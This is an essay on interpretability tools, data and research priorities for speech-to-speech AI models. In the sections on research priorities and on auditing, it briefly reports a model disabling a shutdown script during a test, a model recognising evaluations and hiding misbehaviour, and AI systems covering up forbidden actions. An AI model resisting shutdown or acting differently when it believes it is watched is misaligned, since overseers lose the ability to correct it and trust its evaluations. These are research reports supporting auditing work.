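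TransformerLens supports more than 9,000 language models. Early versions contained a rewritten copy of every architecture, and *Migrating to TransformerLens 3* describes any difference from the original as a potential source of bugs. Version 3 keeps the original model and adds a small piece of connecting code for each architecture. In May 2026, TransformerLens's list of supported architectures had one audio model, HuBERT, which turns speech into vectors but can't answer questions. The developers have also written connecting code for Qwen2-Audio. Anyone who wants to add Moshi can follow the *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, which recommends starting from the closest supported model. Its suggestions include Llama, GPT-2 and T5, but none of these adds 17 streams together as Moshi does.

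The other two libraries, vLLM-Lens and interp-engine, get their speed from vLLM, a program for running language models. vLLM-Lens reads and edits only the residual stream. Interp-engine is newer and offers 34 kinds of hook point. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the library has more than 40 times the throughput of the standard HuggingFace software on one large text model. The announcement doesn't mention any speech models.

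Both may also miss the speech generator. Red Hat's *Expanding AI beyond text* (2026) introduces vLLM-Omni, a separate extension of vLLM for serving models such as Qwen3-Omni. A tool that attaches to ordinary vLLM might therefore reach the Thinker but not the Talker.

| Library | What works on speech models | What needs custom code | What is unclear or undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | Reading and editing components of PyTorch models, at each generation step | Locating audio positions, streams and times | Worked examples with speech |
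| nnterp | Probably a Thinker, after renaming | Moshi's second transformer, separate speech generators | Any test on an audio model |
| TransformerLens | HuBERT, and the text backbone of Qwen2-Audio | Moshi | How well the Qwen2-Audio code handles real recordings |
| vLLM-Lens | Nothing confirmed | Anything outside the residual stream | Support for speech models |
| interp-engine | Nothing confirmed | Probably the speech generator | Support for speech models |

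### Patching one spoken word

To find where Qwen2.5-Omni represents the country in the spoken question "What is the capital of Peru?", a team could copy in the activations for "Chile" from a second recording and check whether the answer changes from Lima to Santiago. This is easy with typed questions, because the two questions differ by one word and often by one token.

The first difficulty in this experiment is getting recordings that differ by one word but have the same delivery. If a synthesiser reads each question from scratch, the pitch and timing of the other words may change too. Matched-content pairs don't help, because they keep the words fixed and vary the delivery.

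The team then has to find the word. A forced aligner gives its start and end times, $t_{\text{start}}$ and $t_{\text{end}}$. If each audio vector covers $\Delta$ seconds and the audio begins at position $p_0$, the word occupies positions

$$p_0 + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{\text{start}}}{\Delta} \right\rfloor \quad \text{to} \quad p_0 + \left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{end}}}{\Delta} \right\rceil - 1.$$

If the word "Peru" lasts from 1.42 to 1.84 seconds in a recording, it overlaps 11 vectors in Qwen2.5-Omni, where each vector covers 40 milliseconds, and 6 in Qwen3-Omni, where each covers 80. If each vector covered 160 milliseconds, the word would overlap 4, and the first would cover 20 milliseconds of "Peru" and 140 milliseconds of the audio before it.

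Even these positions are only approximate. The encoder combines information from different moments before the backbone receives it, so traces of "Peru" can remain outside the window. If the answer stays "Lima", the team can't tell whether the window was too narrow or the backbone had already copied the country elsewhere. The team could measure the spread by adding a click to a recording at a known time and seeing which vectors change.

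"Chile" might also span 9 vectors while "Peru" spans 11. Choosing recordings where both words are equally long is safer than stretching one of them, which would alter the sound. The software should replace all of the word's vectors together, since replacing them one at a time may restore only fragments, as it may have done in SpiritLM. A useful control is to patch in "Peru" from another recording. If the answer is no longer "Lima", the patch itself is disrupting the model.

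**Parallel streams.** The same experiment is harder in Moshi, because the model adds all 17 streams together before the backbone reads them. A researcher can swap the user's eight audio tokens before the sum, but that is the same as splicing the recording. Patching a frame after the sum copies Moshi's own voice and text along with the user's word. Researchers can avoid this by forcing Moshi's output to be identical in both runs until the word has passed, so that only the user's speech differs. This requires software that can feed prescribed tokens into some streams while a recording supplies the others.

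**Live generation.** Moshi keeps producing output while the user talks. The patch has to act for about six frames and then stop, leaving its effects in the model's stored record of earlier frames. Moshi also picks tokens partly at random, so the team needs to hold the random choices constant or repeat the run many times. "Santiago" may begin a few frames later than "Lima" would have, so comparing probabilities at a single frame could miss it. If the streaming software records a sequence of graphics-card operations once and replays it, the replay skips the code that runs the hooks.

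Qwen2.5-Omni's speech generator, the Talker, receives the Thinker's internal vectors as well as its written tokens. After a patch, the text might read "Santiago" while the vectors still contain traces of Peru. To check for this, the team needs hooks in the Talker and must save the audio along with the activations.

Researchers need playback tools to inspect SAE features in speech models. With a text model, a researcher can read the highlighted token in a dozen examples. For speech, the software has to convert each position back into a time and play the sound. If a feature becomes active during "Chile", a 40-millisecond slice is too short to recognise, but a one-second clip contains other sounds.

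In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) averaged the spectrograms of one-second windows centred on each activation, which tended to blur out sounds the examples didn't share. This revealed two features in HuBERT that mark the beginning and end of speech. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes the need to listen to examples by learning linear mappings from features to pitch, loudness and timbre. This would work for a feature that responds to rising pitch, but not for one that responds to the name of a country.

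Most of this code is easy to write. The alignment formula, for example, takes one or two lines. But checking whether it is right for a particular encoder requires a recording with a known answer, so the list of missing tools should include data.

### Data that outlasts a model

Collections such as CREMA-D, VESUS and IViE already supply matched-content pairs, although actors or readers performed them and the sentences rarely call for a reply. Researchers still lack pairs that sound like part of a conversation, with ratings from enough listeners to show which tone people hear. They also lack pairs like the Peru and Chile questions. DeSTA2.5-Audio was trained on CREMA-D, so researchers also need a set of recordings that developers agree to keep out of training data.

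Word timings are easy to share, yet researchers tend to produce their own. Aparin and colleagues used them for 1,000 recordings to label features with speech sounds, and Modica and Landin ran a separate aligner for their study of factual recall. A shared collection should store times in seconds rather than token positions, so the same timings work for all three Qwen-Omni versions. Aligners may be less accurate on laughter, shouting and overlapping voices, so a few hundred examples checked by hand could be more useful than thousands of automatic ones.

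Poor pairs can also distort results about a model's structure. When Cho and colleagues tested a circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with those from a counterfactual run on a different input. Audio circuits generally preserved less of the models' performance than text circuits of the same size. Cho and colleagues suggest that audio processing is spread over more components, which may be right. But if words in the two recordings began at different times, the replacement could have done extra damage to the audio runs. Repeating the test on carefully aligned recordings would separate the two explanations.

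### Can researchers share trained features too?

Training an SAE takes far more computing power than running one, so a released SAE could save other groups a lot of work. Aparin and colleagues used eight graphics cards to train SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper, with about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds for each SAE. They released the code and the trained SAEs.

An SAE is more useful if its features belong to the model and not to the accidents of one training run. Aparin and colleagues tested this by training on the same HuBERT activations from a different random starting point. Two features counted as a match if the frames that activated both made up more than half of the frames that activated either:

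$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} > 0.5.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of frames in which features $a$ and $b$ are active. The abstract says that over 50 percent of features are consistent. The detailed results depend heavily on the layer and the kind of audio. These are the shares of HuBERT's 6,144 features that had a match:

| HuBERT layer | Speech | Environmental sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
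| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

For speech, only layers 10 and 12 have matches for more than half of their features. The test may be somewhat harsh, because a feature for guitars can't be matched in recordings where it never becomes active. But a researcher who downloads the SAE for layer 1 should expect retraining to produce mostly different features.

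Features carried over even less between models. At most 180 of the 6,144 features in a HuBERT layer (about 3 percent) had a match in Whisper. A shared SAE is therefore useful only for the layer and model it was trained on.

Removing a concept also took many features. When Aparin and colleagues deleted the 1,152 features that best distinguished the spoken letter "A", about 19 percent of the total, recognition of "A" almost disappeared. Recognition of other vowels held up until they had deleted more than 27 percent. This gap is evidence that the features separate the vowels to some extent, though the recordings came from only five speakers. They also note that text researchers can remove concepts such as gender or occupation using tens of features. Software designed for concepts that fit in a handful of features may work poorly on speech encoders.

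Some of the released features are still useful. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Steering 100 features cut the rate of these errors from 37 to 11 percent on average, while raising the word error rate on real speech from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. Steering three times as strongly raised the word error rate to 98.4 percent.

### Who names the features?

Thousands of features are too many to label by hand. Faisal and colleagues built AR&D to do it automatically for Qwen2-Audio. For each feature, they ranked recordings by

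$$r = \mu \cdot c,$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average activation over the recording and $c$ is the share of positions at which it is active. An audio model then captioned the top four recordings, and a text model described what the captions had in common.

Experts rated the names of 50 randomly chosen concepts 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 when the same procedure used the model's original neurons. On a collection of everyday sounds, the concepts matched the reference labels with an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.08 for the neurons. Ranking by average activation alone scored 0.42.

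These are good results for sounds such as rain or a dog barking. They say less about speech, because the ranking favours features that stay active for a long time. If a feature is active at strength $a$ for a fraction $f$ of a recording, then $\mu = af$ and $c = f$, so

$$r = af^2.$$

A recording in which the feature is active a tenth of the time scores only a hundredth of what it would if the feature were active throughout. The top recordings for a feature that responds to the sound /k/ will contain mostly other sounds. Faisal and colleagues also kept only the 5,000 features whose top recordings were most similar to each other as whole clips, which would tend to exclude features that are active only briefly.

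The captioning model can lose detail too. Aparin and colleagues used a similar method, and a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" received the description "a man is speaking". They attribute this to the captioner's training, which was mainly on music and other sounds. Gemini's low label scores for CosyVoice3's audio features also suggest a loss of detail. Automatic labeling of speech features would probably work better with word and sound timings, because each label could then reflect what someone was saying at the moment the feature became active.

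### Accurate reconstruction is not enough

Developers of SAEs usually report how accurately the SAEs reconstruct a model's activations. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether this accuracy makes the features understandable. They examined seven audio encoders with SAEs and with transcoders, which predict the next layer's activations through a small number of active features. The best transcoder explained 99.8 percent of the variance. Yet in the small version of Whisper, they found no routes between layers in which every feature responded to a single class of sound.

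Across all layer transitions, the correlation between explained variance and how often features kept to one class was 0.123, so explained variance accounted for about 1.5 percent of the variation in this measure. The correlation could be weak partly because of the choice of classes. A Whisper feature for /k/ might be easy to understand but respond to many types of recording, so it would look unclear when judged by labels such as music or emotion.

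Batra and colleagues also added noise and other distortions to the audio. Whisper's overall vectors kept pointing in much the same direction, but the features a classifier relied on stopped activating. Whisper's score dropped the most of the seven encoders. A team that plans to use released features on audio from phone calls or noisy rooms should test them on that kind of audio first.

High scores on other common tests aren't sufficient either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which some components kept random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. The accent test that Wang and colleagues ran is a fair way to compare codecs that store different amounts of accent information, but it measures whether that information survives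 in the SAE features, and a classifier can use features that no person understands.

A released speech SAE should therefore come with results for a partly random baseline, a second training run and some noisy recordings. Otherwise, each group that downloads it has to run these checks itself, and sharing saves much less effort.

### The argument for building tools first

Researchers who interpret text models have benefited a great deal from shared tools. Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and grew frustrated with the software available to independent researchers. He then used it to study a network trained on the board game Othello, and other researchers used it to automate the search for circuits. Dumas didn't have to write a new system for editing activations, because nnsight already had one.

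Researchers have also put trained features to new uses. Aparin and colleagues used Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 text models, as a standard of comparison for their speech SAEs. NDIF, a service connected to nnsight, lets researchers run experiments on hosted models too large for their own computers. A similar service for Qwen3-Omni would help groups that lack the 60 gigabytes of memory its Thinker needs.

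Shared code also makes errors easier to find. After an update to HuggingFace's software, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a single block of numbers instead of a tuple (a list of items). Code that took the first item had been getting the activations for every prompt in a batch, but now it could get only the first prompt's activations, with no error message. Dumas reports that this corrupted many experiments and that nnterp's automatic tests caught it on the first day. Many speech models have Qwen or Llama backbones, so a speech group writing its own hooks could easily make the same mistake.

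A speech library could run comparable tests whenever it loads a model. Replacing activations with identical copies should change nothing. Replacing the whole input with another recording's should reproduce that recording's answer. In a full-duplex model, an edit at one frame should not change earlier frames.

### The argument for waiting

The text libraries were easier to build because most text models are variations on one design, so a tool for one needed only modest changes to work on the next. Speech-to-speech models differ in how audio enters, how many streams they have and what generates the sound. Qwen's developers changed the link between text and speech in each of three versions, so a library built around Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker would have needed rewriting within the year.

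TransformerLens shows the drawback of choosing a design early. Its original design required someone to rebuild every new architecture, and at version 2 it covered roughly two dozen model families. After the redesign, it supported 48 architectures. The first design was still worth having, since researchers produced years of work with it. But that was possible because many of them wanted to run similar experiments on similar models, and it isn't clear that enough speech researchers do yet.

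The most informative studies of speaking models so far were done without a shared library. Kuli steered Moshi on a laptop, and Nishi found the sudden jump using only inputs and output probabilities. Their experiments also showed which functions matter, such as writing a recording into Moshi's own output stream, while a team that starts with the library has to guess which functions to include.

These arguments are weaker against shared data. Researchers can use a pair of recordings with word timings to test models that don't exist yet, while an SAE becomes obsolete when a developer retrains the layer it describes. A small team could reasonably begin with one experiment, publish its recordings, timings and tests in reusable form, and wait to build a general library until several studies need the same function.

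### Does AI-assisted coding change the answer?

The missing software is becoming much easier to write. Lin built interp-engine with what he calls "carefully directed and validated AI assistance", and nnsight comes with instructions that coding agents can load. If an agent can write the hooks for Moshi in a day, a small team has less reason to spend months on a general library, because it can have the agent write custom code for each experiment.

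Some of the remaining work is checking that existing tools handle speech correctly. TransformerLens, for example, gained connecting code for Qwen2-Audio before anyone had confirmed that it did. The developers wrote the code with Claude Fable 5, in a large batch that covered dozens of architectures. When they ran a tiny test version of the model on text, the output matched the original exactly. But their component tests skipped the audio encoder, because the tests supplied text-shaped input and the encoder needs a spectrogram. They also listed the full 7-billion-parameter model as still awaiting verification.

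Quickly written code makes such checks more important. While adding another model in the same batch, the developers discovered that TransformerLens had been leaving dropout, a source of randomness meant only for training, on in some models during ordinary use. Lin compared interp-engine's output with that of other libraries on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those libraries. Comparison works well when two programs should give identical numbers, but it can't show whether a window of activations contains the word "Peru", because both programs can be built on the same wrong assumption about timing.

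AI can also help with the data by synthesising recordings, aligning them and proposing labels, but it is less reliable for tone of voice. Listeners often heard a different emotion in synthetic clips from the one intended, and the audio models that could label them often miss tone. If a team used one audio model to label the recordings for a test of another, both could make the same mistake and the test would count it as correct. For recordings that test tone, a few hours with a panel of human listeners would probably be a better use of money than more programming.

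## How could a small team decide what to do first?

Two people with six months can't properly study the text backbone, study the information that only speech carries, and build tools for everyone else all at once. They can choose less arbitrarily by writing down how many person-months (months of full-time work by one person) each option would take and what would have to be true for it to be worthwhile. The two calculations below show how. Every number is invented for illustration, and a team should substitute its own estimates.

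### Testing a text result before starting afresh

Suppose researchers have already traced some behaviour of a text model to a particular layer or direction, and a team wants to know how a speech model produces the same behaviour. A fresh study on speech would cost 3 person-months. Alternatively, the team could spend 0.25 person-months, or about a week, testing whether the text result holds for spoken input, and do the fresh study only if it doesn't. If $q$ is the chance that the result transfers, the expected cost is

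$$E = 0.25 + 3(1 - q).$$

At $q = 0.7$, running the test first takes an expected 1.15 person-months, compared with 3 for going straight to the fresh study. The test saves time on average whenever $q$ is above about 0.08, because the expected saving of $3q$ person-months is then more than the 0.25 the test takes.

Nobody has a good estimate of $q$. Refusal transferred almost completely in Qwen2.5-Omni and factual recall only partially in SpiritLM, but two behaviours are far too few to estimate it from. The estimate hardly matters, though, because the threshold is so low that a team should run the test even if it thinks the chance of transfer is only one in five.

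Whether the text result already exists matters more. If the team has to find it first, and that takes 1.5 person-months, the expected work at $q = 0.7$ rises to 2.65 person-months and the threshold rises to 0.58. The calculation therefore supports reusing published results much more strongly than it supports starting new research on text models.

The test also has to give a clear answer, which it didn't in SpiritLM. If half of all tests are inconclusive and the team then has to do the fresh study, the expected effort becomes $0.25 + 3(1 - 0.5q)$ person-months, or 2.20 at $q = 0.7$. The test still saves time on average, but less than half as much as it would if every test were conclusive.

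None of this helps with turn-taking. A text model receives a complete message before it replies, so it never has to judge whether a pause means the speaker has finished. There is therefore no text result to test, and looking for one would take a team 3.25 person-months instead of 3. The same is true of copying a voice or keeping quiet during a silence.

A team that ranked questions by expected cost alone would therefore never study turn-taking, so it should compare value relative to cost. With these numbers, a turn-taking study has to be about 2.6 times (3 / 1.15) as valuable as a study of a transferable question to be an equally good choice. That doesn't seem unreasonable, because nobody can answer the turn-taking question with a text model.

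### When does a shared tool repay its cost?

Building a tool first pays if it saves other studies more time than it takes to build:

$$a \times k \times T \times s > B.$$

A tool saves more time than it takes to build if $akTs > B$, where $a$ is the share of relevant studies that use the tool, $k$ is the number of such studies a month, $T$ is how many months the tool stays useful, $s$ is the person-months it saves each study that uses it, and $B$ is the person-months needed to build it. If $k = 1.5$, $T = 12$, $s = 0.5$ and $B = 6$, a tool used in 30 percent of studies saves 2.7 person-months, which is less than the 6 spent building it. At 70 percent, it saves 6.3, slightly more than the time spent.

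To break even, the tool would have to be used in two-thirds of studies, which is optimistic when nnsight already does part of the job. Even if every study used it, it would need to stay useful for 8 months, a long time given how often speech model designs change.

Most of the benefit goes to other people. If the team runs 3 of the 18 studies in that year, it gets back 1.5 of the 6 person-months it put in. Helping others can be a good reason to build something, but a team that needs its own results soon should know that it may give more time than it gets back.

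Coding agents make it easier to build the library but also easier to do without it, so they change this less than one might expect. If they cut $B$ from 6 to 1.2 and $s$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the break-even share is still two-thirds. They would lower that share only if they reduced the work of building the general library by a larger factor than the work of writing each group's custom code.

Shared recordings look much more worthwhile. Suppose a set of matched questions with checked word timings takes 1 person-month to make, saves 0.25 person-months for each study that uses it, and stays useful for three years. It would then save at least as much time as it took to make if about 7 percent of studies used it. These inputs are invented, like the earlier ones, but recordings do stay useful longer than models.

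The two calculations affect each other. If text results usually transfer, many studies of speech will be one-week tests, and a library that halves the work of a one-week test saves only 0.125 person-months each time. The library takes 6 months to build and would never save that much work, even if everyone used it. A team should therefore have some idea of how often results transfer before it commits to building the library.

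### Which tests should come first?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to try the simplest methods first. Their team at Google DeepMind aims to find out within two weeks whether a line of work is promising, and to drop it if the team finds no evidence that it is.

One of their cases needed only simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. Swapping the order of the recording and the text is a similarly easy test to run on speech models.

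When any of several tests could end a plan, there is a simple rule for ordering them. Suppose test 1 costs $c_1$ and has a chance $p_1$ of stopping the project, and likewise for test 2. Running test 1 first costs $c_1 + (1 - p_1)c_2$ on average, which is the cheaper order when

$$\frac{p_1}{c_1} > \frac{p_2}{c_2}.$$

For example, a one-day test with a 30 percent chance of ending the project should come before a five-day test with a 50 percent chance. The two tests take 4.5 days on average in that order and 5.5 days in the reverse order.

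For a question about how a model handles spoken words, this suggests roughly the following order. The working days are guesses too.

| Test | Days | Result that should change the plan | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model the same 100 questions aloud and in writing | 1 | It rarely answers correctly from speech | Choose another model or task |
| Give the text backbone a transcript of each question | 1 | Its answers, mistakes included, nearly all match the speech model's | Treat this as a question about text and skip the probe |
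| Train a probe on the adapter's output, and another on a network with random weights | 2 | The probes do equally well | Study the encoder or change models |
| Replace activations with identical copies, then with the same word from another recording | 1 | Either replacement changes the answer | Repair the code or the word timings |
| Apply the text result to spoken input, alongside a random direction of the same size | 5 | The text result has little more effect than the random direction | Start the fresh speech study |

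The five tests take ten working days, which fits the two-week limit. For a question about the model's own voice, the team should replace the last test with a one-day check of whether the codec can reproduce the property. Moshi's codec removed much of the anger from real recordings, so a team that checks this first might choose sadness or laughter instead.

Before running the transfer test, the team should decide what will count as success. It might require the text direction to have at least half the effect of a direction fitted on speech, using naturally worded requests on both sides. Otherwise, the team will be tempted to call a ratio of 0.3 "partial transfer" and carry on.

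The team needs a separate test for deciding whether to build tools. It could ask ten groups that work on speech to name a planned study in which they would use the library. Asking for a particular study matters because almost everyone will say that a new library sounds useful. Given the numbers above, fewer than seven concrete answers would be a reason not to build it yet.

### Should interpretability research pay off soon?

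Two-week limits make sense only if useful research tends to show promise early, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether it does. They have mostly argued about text models, but the same question matters for how long a speech team should persist with a line of research.

Nanda and his colleagues used to aim for a complete account of how networks work. They now pick a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measure progress on a proxy task, a testable stand-in for that problem on current models. They changed course partly because of their experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with few features, and in hindsight they couldn't say what a better score meant. They learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks. For instance, classifiers built on SAE features mostly didn't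 perform better on unfamiliar data, although SAEs were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that a researcher who knows what they want to study is better off building a dataset for it. For speech, that favours matched recordings over a new set of SAEs. Nanda and colleagues also welcome work on infrastructure and datasets "once issues are identified", which supports waiting until then to build a library.

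Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards research likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

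The point about unwritten reasoning applies fairly strongly to speech, because full-duplex models have to answer too quickly to write out much reasoning first. The method used to solve the shutdown puzzle is therefore often unavailable.

A deadline also affects whether a tool is worth building. If one person takes six months to build the library, an 18-month horizon leaves 12 months to use it, as in the example above. A 12-month horizon leaves only six, and the library can then save at most 4.5 person-months, less than the six spent building it. A team that wants results soon should be much more reluctant to build large tools.

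Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older goal of full understanding. He compares it to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see at once which assumptions were wrong, instead of scattering print statements and guessing. He also argues that future AI will probably look very different from current models, so a method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. He argues that ambitious work can still get feedback. For example, researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much the model's performance suffers. By his account, every existing method scores zero on the strictest such measures, so there is plenty of room to improve.

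A commenter on Gao's essay replied that no one could hold every detail of an AI system in mind, and that networks often compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the results of removal tests harder to interpret. The commenter seems right about complete understanding, but the reply doesn't address Gao's point about methods that fail without warning, as steering did when Kuli tried to make Moshi sound angry.

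Another criticism, from *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that pragmatic work requires the extra work of looking inside a model but has to compete with methods that don't, so projects survive by beating those methods rather than by explaining anything. This could easily happen in speech. Putting a good speech recogniser in front of a text model might improve answers more than any steering vector, but nobody would learn why the speech model went wrong.

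*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a middle course between the two positions, training an AI assistant to do the interpreting. The assistant learns to predict a model's behaviour from the model's activations, and has to pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. Training it takes many activations paired with outputs. For a speech model, someone would have to collect those first, so this is a tools-first plan with a higher value of $B$.

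Some researchers are also newly optimistic that models can be fully understood. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most individual neurons are understandable without an SAE, and that researchers misread the early evidence to the contrary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on the text side of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy which passages would activate it, though this was a fairly easy test because the alternatives were random text. On a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage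 from switching it off.

If these descriptions hold up, speech researchers could use them for another transfer test that needs few resources. A team could take a neuron in a text backbone that responds to mentions of Colorado, say the word aloud to the speech model built on that backbone, and see whether the neuron responds. Testing a few hundred neurons this way would show which kinds of concept activate the same neurons in speech as in text, without the team having to train an SAE.

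For the first month, the two sides would probably both advise a speech team to pick a question with a checkable answer and run tests that take few resources. They would disagree once the team has a finding and has to choose between applying it and explaining it further. Gao's argument about future models is a good reason to explain it further, but in speech, a team can find out whether a result will last with fewer resources by repeating it on a model with a different design.

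A small team might reasonably relax the time limit on some speech questions. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team often explores without a defined task and uses one only to check the result at the end. One such project, on the character that an AI assistant adopts, took a month or two to produce any findings. They think this approach works because the team has excellent research judgement and gets early access to new models that hardly anyone has examined. A speech team can't count on having that judgement, but full-duplex models are similarly unexplored. But Nanda and colleagues also distrust findings from models far behind the best ones, and Moshi dates from 2024. Four weeks of open exploration on a recent full-duplex model therefore seems defensible, though four months on Moshi alone would be harder to justify.

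### How does the goal change the order?

A team that wants to audit a deployed assistant such as GPT-Live should start by playing it matched recordings and comparing its replies. If the team finds something worrying, such as worse safety advice for callers who sound drunk, it should check whether an open model does the same before looking inside one. If none does, the internals of an open model probably won't explain the problem, and the team should run more behavioural tests instead.

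Auditors with access to activations have better options. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero because the model recognised the tests. Researchers used a single pair of prompts to compute a direction for that recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda and colleagues cite this as an example of a simple steering vector doing better than SAEs. They also note that realistic tests are hard to write because the model can spot text written by a language model. Synthetic voices could similarly reveal that a spoken conversation is a test, so an audit of a voice assistant should include human callers from the start.

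Auditors could also try a tool from text research. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The team released its code and trained versions of the tool for several popular open models.

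If one of those versions fits the backbone of a speech model, trying it on spoken input would take days. Ultravox would be the natural place to start because its language model is unchanged. The team should first check whether the tool rebuilds activations from spoken questions as accurately as those from typed ones. If it doesn't, its descriptions of speech aren't worth reading, and retraining it on speech would be a much larger project. Even accurate rebuilding doesn't prove that a description is true, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a tool can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for.

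A team that mainly wants to understand speech should give the transfer test lower priority and begin with something that text models don't do, such as Moshi's sudden jump into unprompted speech. The team could patch in activations from a run in which Moshi stayed silent. If patching the early and middle layers doesn't prevent the jump, the cause is probably in the model's stored record of earlier frames, and the team should patch that next. If the team can't find the cause in four weeks, it should try another full-duplex model before giving up on the question.

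If the team wants to serve other researchers, it should do the interviews first and the programming last. It should still run one experiment of its own, publish the recordings and the checks on the code, and count how many outside groups use them within six months. If several groups use them and all ask for the same function, the team has a real estimate of $a$ and a good reason to build that function. If no group uses them, the team will have learned this after about one person-month of work instead of six.
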